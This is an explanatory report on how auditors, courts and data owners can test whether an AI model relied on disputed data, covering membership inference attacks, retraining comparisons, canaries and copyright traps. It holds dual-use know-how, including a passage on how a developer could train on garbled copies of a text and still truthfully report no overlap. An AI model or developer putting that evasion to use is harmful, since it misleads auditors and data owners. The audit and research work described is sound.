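# Verifying whether an AI model relied on particular data

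## What it means to say a model did not use certain data

A non-reliance claim is a statement that an AI model, or one of its outputs, did not depend on specified data. Developers make such claims about novels and newspaper articles when copyright holders sue them, about exam questions when a test score looks suspiciously high, and about customers' private chatbot conversations. The developer is whoever trained the model, the claimant is whoever says the developer used their data, and the verifier is whoever must decide between them, such as a judge, a regulator, an auditor, or sometimes the public.

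A language model's output comes with no record of the training texts that shaped it, so the verifier cannot look up its sources. "We did not use your data" also has at least four meanings. Some are fairly easy to establish, but one is very hard to establish directly for a large model.

### How data reaches an answer

A language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its predictions depend on numbers called weights (or parameters), and a large model has billions of them. OpenAI's help page *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. The training software then computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the real next word little probability. It shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss and goes on to the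 next piece of text.

OpenAI adds that its models do not retain copies of what they train on. The weights do not store documents as files, but a model can still reproduce text from its training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 1.6 billion parameters the first 25 tokens of its training documents. The model produced the next 25 tokens exactly for 151,598 passages.

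Training happens in stages, and developers of commercial models publish little about them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model family that the Allen Institute for AI trained in the usual order and released with every dataset and intermediate version. The 32-billion-parameter model first went through pretraining on 5.5 trillion tokens, largely web text and scientific PDFs. Next came midtraining on a smaller selection with a lot of mathematics and code, and then a short stage that taught the model to handle long documents. Post-training turned the result into an assistant. In this stage, the model was trained to imitate sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on problems with automatic rewards for good answers. Throughout training, the software saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment.

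A particular text can enter at any of these stages. For example, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex unless they opt out, and an opt-out covers only new conversations. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs-up on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the whole conversation. By default, it does not train on business customers' conversations. OpenAI also uses its models to write some of the training material for later models, so a text can reach a later model in a form that its author would not recognise.

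A model can also use data without any change to its weights. While the model is answering, the software around it can run a web search, open a file or execute a program, and paste the result into the model's input. This use leaves a trace in the operator's logs, if the operator keeps them.

### Four claims under one sentence

A developer who denies using some data may be making any of these claims:

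- *No lookup*: no person and no program opened the data in the course of producing the output.
- *No membership*: the data was not in the training set.
- *No derived data*: nothing made from the data was in the training set either, whether a summary, a quotation, a paraphrase, a de-identified extract or an exercise that another model wrote from it.
- *No dependence*: the output would have been the same without the data.

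The no-lookup and no-membership claims can be true while the no-dependence claim is false, as in this invented case. Over one spring, a logistics planner works out an unusual rule for scheduling deliveries in long sessions with a chatbot. The developer's software later strips the names from these chats and has a model turn them into practice problems with worked solutions. Forty of these problems are used to train the next model. In the autumn, a competitor asks the new model for a scheduling method and gets the planner's rule. Complete logs show that nobody opened the planner's chats to produce the answer, so the no-lookup claim is true. The no-membership claim is also true on a literal reading, because the chats themselves never entered the training set. But the new model produces the rule in 300 of 1,000 attempts, while the same model trained without the forty problems would produce it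 once in 1,000. The answer therefore depended on the planner's work, and the no-dependence claim is false.

Developers can make one of these claims without making the next. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI wrote that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but that it could not rule out help from de-identified data. If the no-lookup, no-membership and no-derived-data claims are all true, there is almost no way the model could have relied on the data, unless somebody who knew the data chose the question or worded the prompt.

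Even "in the training set" needs a definition. Developers usually count a text as present if it shares a run of tokens or characters with the training data, but the required length varies. Liu and colleagues report that Meta used 8 tokens for Llama 3 and OpenAI used 50 characters for GPT-4. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that near-duplicates are effectively members, because the model was trained on their content, and counts a text as a member if it is within a set edit distance of a training text.

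The choice of definition matters because a literal one is easy to get around. Liu and colleagues took three recent texts, including an excerpt from a New York Times article, and created up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. One method replaced tokens at short intervals with random ones, so that no long run of the original survived. After further training on versions with half the tokens replaced, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete its target text word for word. A developer could train on such versions deliberately and truthfully report no overlap. Ordinary excerpts and sloppy transcripts create a milder version of the same problem without any bad intent.

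### Counterfactual dependence

The no-dependence claim compares the world as it is with a world in which the data was missing. To state it exactly, let D be the training data, x the data in dispute, q the prompt, and O the set of outputs that the dispute is about. The size of the dependence is then

Δ = Pr(output in O, given q, after training on D) − Pr(output in O, given q, after training on D without x)

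The output depends counterfactually on x if the two probabilities differ. In the planner's case, Δ is 0.300 − 0.001, or 0.299. For a long proof, where both probabilities may be very small, their ratio is more informative than their difference.

Both terms are probabilities for two reasons. The model picks its words partly at random, and training is also partly random because it starts from random weights and shuffles the data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, point out that hardware noise alone prevents any two runs from ending with exactly the same weights. For this reason, *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), which is about making models forget, compares a model with the whole distribution of retrained models rather than with a single one. A developer can therefore defend the claim that the output would have been about as likely without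 the data, but not that it would have been the same.

The choice of O, the set of outputs, also matters. The exact wording of a proof may be improbable whatever the training data, while "some correct proof by this method" may be likely with or without the disputed data. A claimant and a developer who choose different sets can therefore reach different conclusions, each correct for the set they chose.

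*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this quantity. Self-influence is the effect of x on the model's predictions about x itself, such as whether the model would still label a photograph correctly if that photograph had been missing from the training data. Cross-influence is the effect of x on the model's predictions about something else. The planner's complaint and most others about a valuable output concern cross-influence. Many of the available tests measure something closer to self-influence, since they check whether the model responds to x as it does to data it was trained on. Such tests could miss cross-influence, because a model could learn a method from a text and retain little of its wording.

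The training set can also include x without x affecting the model's output. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of removing two circles and a star from a dataset of shapes. A model trained on the remaining shapes still gets the circles right, because many other circles are left, but it fails on the star. So a developer who turns out to have trained on the data may still be right that the output did not depend on it.

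If a training set holds fifty near-copies of an article, removing any one of them may change nothing, so a developer could report for each copy that the model did not depend on it, even though the fifty together may have been decisive. Anyone testing for dependence therefore has to decide first what counts as x, and statistics cannot settle that. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical model whose developer removed every line of the Harry Potter books but kept the encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan pages. That model would still assign the published text a higher probability than a version whose hero is called Leo Osborne. Whether it "used" the book depends on whether the reviews count as part of x. A court might well say they do not, but if the developer's own software paraphrased a private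 conversation, it is hard to see why the paraphrase should not count.

### Retraining without the data

The direct way to measure Δ is to retrain the model without x and compare the results. *TRAP* (2026) calls models trained without the sample the "cleanest reference". Both sets of models learn the same task from data that is identical except for x, so whatever they would have learned anyway cancels out and the effect of x remains. Other methods estimate or bound Δ, and researchers judge them by how closely they match the result of retraining.

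Liu and colleagues ran this experiment at small scale. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens, listed the passages that each model could complete word for word, deleted those passages from the data and trained again from scratch. With exact copies deleted, the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. In every case the team examined, it found near-duplicates that the filter had missed. The strictest filter deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed passage. This reduced the figure to about 1%, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But it also removed about 31% of all the training tokens, so the second model differed from the first in much more than the listed passages, which makes it harder to attribute differences between the models to those passages.

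For a large model, the main obstacle to retraining is cost. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 high-end chips, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million, and it is a modest model by commercial standards. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $500 million on computing power in 2024 for the final training runs of all the models it released, combined. One rerun is also seldom enough, because training is random and a single retrained model might differ from the original by chance. A careful comparison therefore needs several runs with x and several without.

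Some methods reduce the compute needed for retraining. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) trains many models on random subsets of the data, so that each text is present for some models and absent for others, and the same models can be used to test every text. *TRAP* uses only two models, trained on complementary halves of the data, but its results are noisy. Both methods measure the effect of x on models trained for the test, which may differ from its effect on the disputed model. A more promising option is available for data added late in training. If a conversation entered only in post-training, the checkpoint from the end of pretraining is the same with or without it, so the rerun can start there. For Olmo 3, that would mean repeating about 9 of the 56 days of training. The developer must have kept the checkpoint and know exactly when the data was added.

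A claimant cannot do any of this alone, because only the developer has the data and the code. The remaining options are to limit Δ in advance, as differential privacy does, or to draw inferences from what the verifier can see.

### What the verifier can see

Auditors define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box access includes the training data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits it to the model's internals and puts training data, code and logs in a separate class, "outside-the-box". This separation is useful for non-reliance claims because the weights alone do not reveal what data was used to train the model. The levels in the table are easiest to read as cumulative, though a verifier may get logs without weights.

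| Access | What the verifier holds | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with token probabilities | Statistical evidence of membership, and now and then a reproduced passage |
| Weights | The model itself, perhaps with checkpoints | The exact loss on any text, hence stronger statistical evidence |
| Training data | The full text for every stage | Whether x or a near-copy was a member; derived data only if a search can recognise it |
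| Full logs | Records of data processing, training, retrieval and tool use | Whether anyone looked x up, and what the developer made from it |

Most outsiders are in the top row. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes access beyond queries as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) suggests that extra data or computing power can sometimes make up for access a company refuses. That may help with statistical tests, but a claimant still could not use it to find out what a paraphrasing program did to a conversation eight months earlier.

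The bottom row is only as reliable as the records. Choi and colleagues consider a verifier who receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and must determine whether the developer has swapped in a different dataset. Repeating the whole training run would be thorough, but a government that did so routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Checks that use less computing power can catch large substitutions but will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points, which is a serious gap when the dispute is about one book or one conversation.

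### Error rates, and why a denial needs more than an accusation

A verifier who cannot retrain the model has to test the existing one and guess whether x was in its training data. Judging such a test starts with the null hypothesis that the model was trained without x. Zhang and colleagues make this hypothesis precise by imagining that the developer collects a dataset containing x, then tosses a coin to decide whether to delete x before training. The test computes a number from the finished model, such as its loss on x, and is positive if that number falls in a range the tester chose beforehand. The false positive rate is how often the test is positive when the developer deleted x, and the true positive rate, or power, is how often it is positive when x stayed in.

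The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed result if the developer used the data, divided by the probability of the same result if the developer did not. Multiplying the odds that the developer used the data, as estimated before the test, by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

Suppose a test has 20% power and a 1% false positive rate, and the developer used the data in half of 2,000 disputes. Of the 1,000 developers who used it, 200 test positive and 800 negative. Of the 1,000 who did not, 10 test positive and 990 negative. Since 200 of the 210 positive results are correct, a positive result raises the probability of use from 50% to about 95%, a likelihood ratio of 20. But 800 of the 1,790 negative results come from developers who used the data, so a negative result lowers the probability only to about 45%. Its likelihood ratio is 0.81, where a ratio of 1 would mean the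 result was not evidence either way.

The 95% figure depends on the false positive rate. If the true rate is 10% rather than 1%, a positive result leaves the probability at 67%, which is weak support for an accusation. Measuring the rate properly would require training models without x, and so bring back the cost of retraining. Zhang and colleagues conclude that many published tests have no sound error rate for commercial models. Even a sound positive result would show only that x was in the training data, and the developer could still argue that x made no difference to the output.

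How well a negative test result supports a denial depends mainly on the test's power. If the odds of use start out even, a test with a 1% false positive rate needs about 95% power for a negative result to lower the probability of use to 5%. Repeating a weak test helps only if the repetitions fail for unrelated reasons. Ten independent negatives at 20% power would lower the probability from 50% to about 11%, but ten tests that all rely on the same model's loss on the same text are far from independent. A developer who says that a test with 20% power "found no evidence" of use may be reporting the result accurately, but the test would have given the same result four times in five if the data had been used. A negative result from such a test therefore gives almost no support to a denial, even though a positive result can support an accusation.

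## Membership inference: guessing from a model's behaviour

Membership inference means trying to work out from a model's behaviour whether its training set contained a given item. Security researchers developed it to measure how much models leak about private records such as hospital files, which is why they call each method an attack. In a dispute over training data, the attacker is usually a claimant who can query the model but cannot open the dataset. Training lowers a model's loss on the items in its training set, and most methods rely on this effect. They differ in how they test whether a loss is suspiciously low.

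### The loss threshold test

For a text x made of the tokens x₁ to xₙ, a language model's loss is

L(x) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ given x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The loss threshold test reports x as a member if L(x) is below a number τ that the tester has chosen.

A text's loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A nursery rhyme has a low loss in almost any model, while a page of rare chemical names may have a high loss even in a model trained on it. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) applied the test to a classifier of small photographs, half of which were in its training set. The test was right about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But only 48% of the 1% of photographs with the lowest loss were members, so for this classifier a low loss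 was no evidence of use. A high loss was good evidence that a photograph had not been used, since the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

### Shadow models and the likelihood ratio attack

A better test asks what the model's output would look like with and without the item in the training set. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, estimated this with shadow models, which are imitations of the target model that the tester trains on known data. Their attack has four steps:

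1. Gather data similar to the target's training data and train several shadow models on different samples of it.
2. Query each shadow model with records from its own training set and with as many records from outside it. Label the outputs "in" or "out".
3. Train another classifier, the attack model, to predict these labels from the outputs.
4. Query the target model with the disputed record x and give the output f(x), along with the record's correct category y, to the attack model. It returns an estimate of Pr(x was in the training set, given y and f(x)).

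The attack used 20 shadow models against models that Google's and Amazon's cloud services had trained on 10,000 shopping histories. A median of 94% of the records it labelled as members were members for the Google model, and 74% for the Amazon model. Guessing would give 50%. These small models had overfitted, meaning they did much better on their training records than on new ones. Large language models usually overfit far less, because developers train them on huge datasets and often go through most of the text only once.

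The attack model of Shokri and colleagues learns one rule for all records in a category. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced, instead builds a separate comparison for each item. The tester trains many models, half of them with x and half without, and records the loss of each on x. The tester then fits one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with x and another to the losses of those trained without it. The score is the height of the first curve at the target model's loss, divided by the height of the second:

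Λ(x) = N(L(x); μ_in, σ_in²) / N(L(x); μ_out, σ_out²)

Here N is the bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose the page of chemical names has an average loss of 4.0 in models trained without it and 3.6 in models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the target model's loss is 3.65, the ratio is about 4.5, which is moderate evidence of membership. A loss threshold low enough to exclude the nursery rhyme would not flag this page.

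For classifiers, Carlini and colleagues first rescale the model's confidence to fit a bell curve better. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test has more power at a given false positive rate than one that thresholds the exact likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, and *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) warns that LiRA may lose power when the losses do not follow a bell curve.

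At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in the photograph experiment, while the loss threshold test found none. On a small language model trained 20 times on half a million sentences, LiRA found 1.4%. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concluded that earlier work had overstated the attack's effectiveness. When developers prevent overfitting and members are rare among the items tested, the share of LiRA's positive results that are correct falls substantially from nearly 100%.

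LiRA also takes a lot of computation, since it usually requires training dozens of models under the same conditions as the target. A related method, RMIA, needs fewer models because it compares x with a large pool of other texts. Even so, *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes retraining as the main obstacle to using such attacks in routine large-scale audits.

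### Cheaper tests for language models

Most tests for language models therefore use only the target model and try to correct for a text's difficulty in some other way:

- *Compression*: divide the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard program. Repetitive text compresses well, so its low loss counts for less.
- *Least likely tokens*: average the log-probabilities of only the k% of tokens that the model finds least probable. This test is called Min-K%. In "the van leaves the depot at 04:17", most words are easy to guess, but a model that gives "04:17" a high probability may have trained on the sentence.
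- *Neighbours*: compare the loss on x with the loss on slightly altered versions of x.
- *Changed context or weights*: put other text in front of x, or add small random changes to the weights, and measure how much the loss on x moves.

These tests need token probabilities, which commercial services often withhold. DE-COP (Duarte and colleagues, 2024) needs only answers to multiple-choice questions. The tester takes a passage from a book, has another model write three paraphrases, and asks the target model which of the four versions is the original. Because models may favour certain answer positions, the tester repeats the question with the versions in all 24 possible orders. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. A higher score may come from training on the passage or from a general ability to tell human writing from machine paraphrase, so the tester needs a baseline from passages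 the model cannot have trained on. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) proposes another quiz-style test for models that reveal only their answers.

### How well the tests work

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Early results for language models, with AUCs around 0.8, were largely an artefact of the test data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, counted more than ten new attacks within months and noted that researchers had mostly evaluated them on datasets collected after the models were trained. One such benchmark, WikiMIA, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. A simple word-counting program that never queried a language model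 identified 94.7% of the members at a 5% false positive rate, because it could tell old articles from new ones. The published attacks may have done much the same.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, avoided this problem for open models. Training software shuffles the data before training starts. For a checkpoint from partway through the first pass, the texts already used are members and the texts not yet used are non-members, and only the shuffle determines which texts fall in each group. They applied this method to Pythia, an open model family with a published training order, testing models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They first confirmed that word-counting programs scored at chance on their data. Then they ran six tests, including the loss threshold, the compression test and two versions of Min-K%. No AUC was significantly above 0.5 for any model size.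 At a 1% false positive rate, the tests identified between 0.6% and 2.5% of members, with the highest figure coming from the smallest model. The tests might still work on some kinds of text, such as code, where earlier studies had more success.

Tests that need little compute might fail because they are badly designed, or because language models reveal too little about single texts for any test to succeed. To find out which, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran LiRA at a larger scale than anyone had attempted before. They trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 50 million web texts each. For each attack, they used 128 comparison models, each trained on a random half of a common pool, so every text was in about half of the training sets.

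LiRA clearly beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models were trained for one pass over a standard amount of data. The AUC was 0.592 for the 10-million-parameter model, 0.699 for the 85-million one, 0.547 for the 489-million one and 0.553 for the largest. More comparison models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%. Hayes and colleagues also took a pool of about 14 million texts, half of which were members of one model's training set, and examined the 1,000 that LiRA most strongly marked as members. Of those 1,000 texts, 287 (29%) were not members.

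Texts were much easier to detect when the model had trained on them more than once. For a model with 140 million parameters trained on about 524,000 texts, the AUC rose from 0.604 after one pass to 0.864 after two and almost 1 after thirteen. Longer texts and texts that came late in training also tended to be easier to detect. Tests should therefore work better for a small dataset that a developer used several times near the end of training than for a web page that appeared once near the beginning.

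An average can also hide unreliable results for individual texts. The final version of the study, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), adds that many decisions about single texts are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip. If the developer had shuffled the same data differently, the test could have given the opposite answer for the same text.

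### Why a positive result does not prove use

Zhang and colleagues object that a claimant cannot retrain a commercial model without the text x, and so cannot measure a test's false positive rate directly. Better tests would not remove this objection. Researchers have tried to estimate the false positive rate by running the test on other texts known not to be in the training data.

Zhang and colleagues show with an invented case that estimating a test's false positive rate from other non-members can fail completely. Suppose that, in models trained without a text x, the loss on x is 0 in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while every other non-member always has a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 then has an actual false positive rate of 50% for x. But a claimant who tries the test on a thousand other non-members will get no false positives and report a rate of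 zero. The claimant has varied the text and kept the model fixed, but the false positive rate for x depends on how its result varies across models trained without it.

One way to avoid this is to rank x only against texts that could equally well have been in its place. If the claimant originally picked x at random from a set of m candidates, and the model is independent of that choice, x has at most a k/m chance of ranking in the top k. Zhang and colleagues consider three ways to find such candidates after the fact.

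The first is to use articles published after the model's cutoff date, when its training data ends. If that date is accurate, these articles are certainly non-members, but they describe later events and may differ in topic and style, the same flaw that spoiled WikiMIA. An older article can therefore rank above all of them even if the model never trained on it.

The second is to match the two groups closely, for example by comparing preprints from the month before the cutoff with preprints from the month after. This removes most of the difference in date, but it only works for texts published just before the cutoff. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, because developers sometimes add later data. The test may also have little power. A developer with a February cutoff could have last copied the preprint site the previous summer, so that none of the supposed members were in the training set,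 even if thousands of the site's older papers were.

The third is to use unpublished drafts. A newspaper could show that a model gives its published articles a lower loss than their earlier drafts. One objection is that a final version is usually more polished than a draft, so it might be more predictable anyway. Zhang and colleagues consider a second problem more serious, and they designed the earlier Harry Potter example to isolate it. Suppose J. K. Rowling had drawn the hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was just as likely as "Harry Potter". The two versions of the book would then be perfectly matched. But publication spread the real name across the web, so even a model not trained on any line of the books would assign the real version a higher probability. To measure the false positive rate correctly, someone would have to rewrite every mention of Harry Potter on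 the web, undo the books' influence on popular culture, and retrain the model.

However, the Harry Potter comparison supports a weaker conclusion. If the name was chosen at random, the model's strong preference for the real version shows that the choice reached the training data, either through the book or through texts about it. That would be evidence against a developer who claimed to have used neither the book nor anything derived from it, but not against one who claimed only to have left out the book.

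The same ambiguity affects less famous texts. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that non-members often overlap with the training data. If a test flags a text because a near-copy was in the training set, the result is a false positive under a literal definition of membership, but a claimant whose work the developer paraphrased would call it a correct detection.

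The checkpoint method of Wang and colleagues avoids the three problems because a random shuffle separates members from non-members. But it requires the training data and its exact order, and anyone who has those can search the data for x directly. The method is therefore of little use to a claimant facing a closed model, though it is useful for finding out which tests work.

### Dataset inference

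Dataset inference is meant to overcome the weakness of single-text tests by pooling their results. The tester averages the scores of hundreds or thousands of passages from the same source and compares that average with the average for similar passages the developer could not have obtained. Maini and colleagues proposed this for language models in 2024, and the unpublished drafts mentioned above are one of the comparison sets they suggested.

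Pooling many passages can turn a very weak signal into a strong one. If a test has an AUC of 0.55 and its scores follow bell curves of equal width, members score on average about 0.18 standard deviations higher than non-members, which is nearly invisible for a single passage. With 1,000 independent passages in each group, the difference between the two averages is about four times its standard error, which would almost never happen by chance. Passages from the same book are not fully independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

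But pooling amplifies any difference between the two groups, whatever its cause. If drafts are harder to predict than finished articles by the same 0.18 standard deviations, comparing 1,000 of each will give an equally strong result for a model trained on none of them, and adding more will make the false result look more certain. Dataset inference therefore addresses the objection that the signal is too weak, but not the one about the false positive rate.

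Membership inference remains useful when a large body of text has a randomly chosen comparison set. For example, an exam maker could write 2,000 questions, publish a random half and keep the rest secret. If a model later did better on the published half by more than chance would explain, the published questions or something derived from them very probably influenced it. Like the canaries in the next section, this method requires planning before publication, and it can't help someone with a single disputed conversation.

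### The O'Reilly books study

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used pooled multiple-choice tests to investigate whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books. They took 13,962 passages of around 120 words from 34 books by O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher with which co-author Tim O'Reilly is affiliated. Some passages came from free previews, which consist of the first 1,500 characters of each chapter and all of chapters one and four. The rest were behind the paywall.

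Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the paraphrases. For each book, the team calculated how often an OpenAI model picked out the original passages. The AUC measured how well this rate separated books published before the model's cutoff from books published after it.

| Model | AUC, paywalled text | AUC, free previews | Correct answers on books from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.64 | 31% |
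| GPT-4o Mini | 0.56 | 0.55 | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.64 | 78% |

The score of 0.82 means that a randomly chosen older book had a higher recognition rate than a randomly chosen newer one about 82% of the time. It is not the probability that OpenAI trained on a given book. Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books, and note that all the tested books were available in LibGen, a pirate library.

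They also call their main finding preliminary. With only 34 books, the book-level scores are very uncertain. Small models are hard to test, so GPT-4o Mini may have scored low because it memorises text poorly rather than because its training data was different. Stronger models are also better at recognising human writing in general, as the last column shows. Rosenblat and colleagues warn that the method could stop working on single passages once that baseline passes 96%. They add that users may have sent some excerpts to OpenAI by pasting them into a chatbot.

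The comparison books came out after the cutoff, so the study falls under the first of Zhang and colleagues' three cases. Rosenblat and colleagues try to rule out an effect of date by pointing to GPT-4o Mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o. If older books were simply easier to recognise, GPT-4o Mini should have shown the same pattern. This comparison helps only if the smaller model was capable of showing that pattern. GPT-4o may have learned more about the older software these books describe from public manuals and forums, making it better at detecting errors in paraphrases. That would raise its score on older books even if it had not been trained on them.

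The contrast between paywalled and free text is stronger evidence, because both come from the same books and so have the same dates. Date alone could explain the contrast only if its effect were much larger for the paywalled passages. But the free passages are mostly introductory material, which Rosenblat and colleagues describe as more formulaic and therefore perhaps less memorable. The study is a good reason to ask OpenAI for its training records, but it does not prove the accusation, because it cannot give a false positive rate.

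### What a negative result is worth

A developer might offer a negative result from the same tests in its defence, but this would be very weak evidence given the low power measured so far. For the largest Pythia model, the best of the six tests Wang and colleagues tried found 1.6% of members at a 1% false positive rate. If the probability of use is initially 50%, a negative result from that test lowers it to 49.8%.

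LiRA does only slightly better. The best AUC that Hayes and colleagues measured under standard training conditions was slightly below 0.70. With an AUC of 0.70, and again assuming bell curves of equal width, the test would find about 6% of members at a 1% false positive rate, and a negative result would lower the probability of use to 49%. To support a denial, a developer could reasonably argue for a threshold that misses few members, even if it flags many non-members. If the threshold caught 95% of members, a negative result would lower the probability to about 21%. But the test would also flag about 82% of texts that were never in the training set, so most honest developers would fail it.

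The loss test on photographs seems more promising, since only non-members had the highest losses. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* likewise describes most tests without per-text calibration as strong at detecting non-membership. But this pattern depends on the model fitting its training data closely. On Pythia, the loss test performed at chance overall, so at most a small group of texts could have losses high enough to show that they were absent from the training data.

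A negative result is stronger evidence when the developer can show that the test would have detected the data. Suppose the dispute is about a small dataset that the developer would have trained on several times during post-training. The developer could start from the last checkpoint before that stage, train some models with the dataset and some without, and measure how often the test flags each group. If it caught nearly all of the models trained with the dataset and rarely flagged the others, a negative result for the released model would strongly support the developer's denial. The verifier would still have to trust the developer's account of how the data would have been used, or check it against the training records.

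Even then, the result would cover only the text the developer tested. In the planner's case, a test on the original chats could correctly come out negative even though the new model had learned the planner's rule from the forty problems made from those chats.

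## Planted markers and memorised text: tests with a known error rate

An outsider cannot measure the false positive rate of a membership test on ordinary text, because that would mean retraining the model without that text. Data owners can avoid this problem by making a random choice before publishing and checking later whether the model reflects it. If the developer never used the data, the model can match the choice only by chance, and the probability of that is easy to calculate.

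### The canary rank test

A canary is a randomly chosen string that an owner plants in data so as to test later whether a developer trained on it. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. The test has four steps:

1. The publisher fixes a set X of possible strings and a cut-off rank k.
2. It draws one string x from X, giving every string the same chance, and includes x in the article.
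3. When the developer has released a model, the publisher computes the model's loss on every string in X and sorts the strings from lowest loss to highest.
4. The test is positive if x is among the first k.

If the developer did not train on x, the false positive rate is at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of strings in X. To see why, take any model f whose training did not depend on the draw. The losses put the strings in some order, and at most k of them can fill the first k places. The publisher was equally likely to draw any string, so the chance of having drawn one of those k is at most k/|X|. This is true of every such model, so it is also true on average over all the models that the developer might have trained:

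Pr(rank of x ≤ k) = average over f of Pr(rank of x under f ≤ k) ≤ k/|X|

The proof doesn't depend on the model's training data or design, so it holds for closed commercial models too. Any model will favour some strings, such as 123-456-789, whatever its training data. The bound includes the small chance that the publisher draws one of them.

The proof assumes that the publisher draws x at random, with every possible value equally likely. It also assumes that if the developer did not train on x, nothing else in the training data depends on the draw. A famous character's name fails this second assumption because other people write about the character. A meaningless string in a hidden part of a web page should meet it, since hardly anyone but a crawler will read it. However, if another site copies the whole page, the developer may have picked up the string there. A positive result therefore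 shows that the developer trained on some text containing the canary, but not necessarily the publisher's own copy.

Suppose the publisher randomly draws the identifier 456-844-200. There are a billion possible identifiers, too many to score, so the publisher picks 9,999 others at random and computes the model's loss on all 10,000. If the model did not use the publisher's data, the real identifier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having the lowest loss. To claim a lower error rate, the publisher has to score more alternatives.

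Many weak results can also add up to a strong one. If 400 articles each carry their own identifier, the publisher can calculate for each article the percentage of alternative identifiers that have a lower loss than the real one. If the model did not use the articles, these percentages should average 50%, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. An average of 45% would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 tries. Unlike the texts compared in dataset inference, the real identifiers and the alternatives differ only by a random draw.

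### Copyright traps and watermarks

The bound covers only false positives. Finding out whether a model remembers a canary at all takes experiments. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, using an idea from mapmakers, who used to add fictitious streets to their maps to catch copyists.

Meeus and colleagues had a language model write random passages, called traps, and inserted each one at random places in a public-domain book. Each book had its own trap, which appeared between 1 and 1,000 times. A partner team included 7,500 of these books in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. Training covered the books twice. The researchers then compared the traps with passages they had generated the same way but kept out of the training data. The table gives the AUC of a test that divides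 the model's loss on a passage by another model's loss on the same passage.

| Length of trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.75 |

A 50-token trap repeated 100 times was almost undetectable, and even the best result was modest. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.75 means the test would catch about 8% of traps at a 1% false positive rate. But an owner with thirty books, each containing its own long trap repeated 1,000 times, could average the results and detect use about 99% of the time. Among 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable wording to about 0.8 for the least predictable.

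Repeating a trap a thousand times would ruin a novel. Meeus and colleagues suggest that online publishers could instead spread a trap across many articles as invisible text, and they confirmed that a standard web crawler collects such text.

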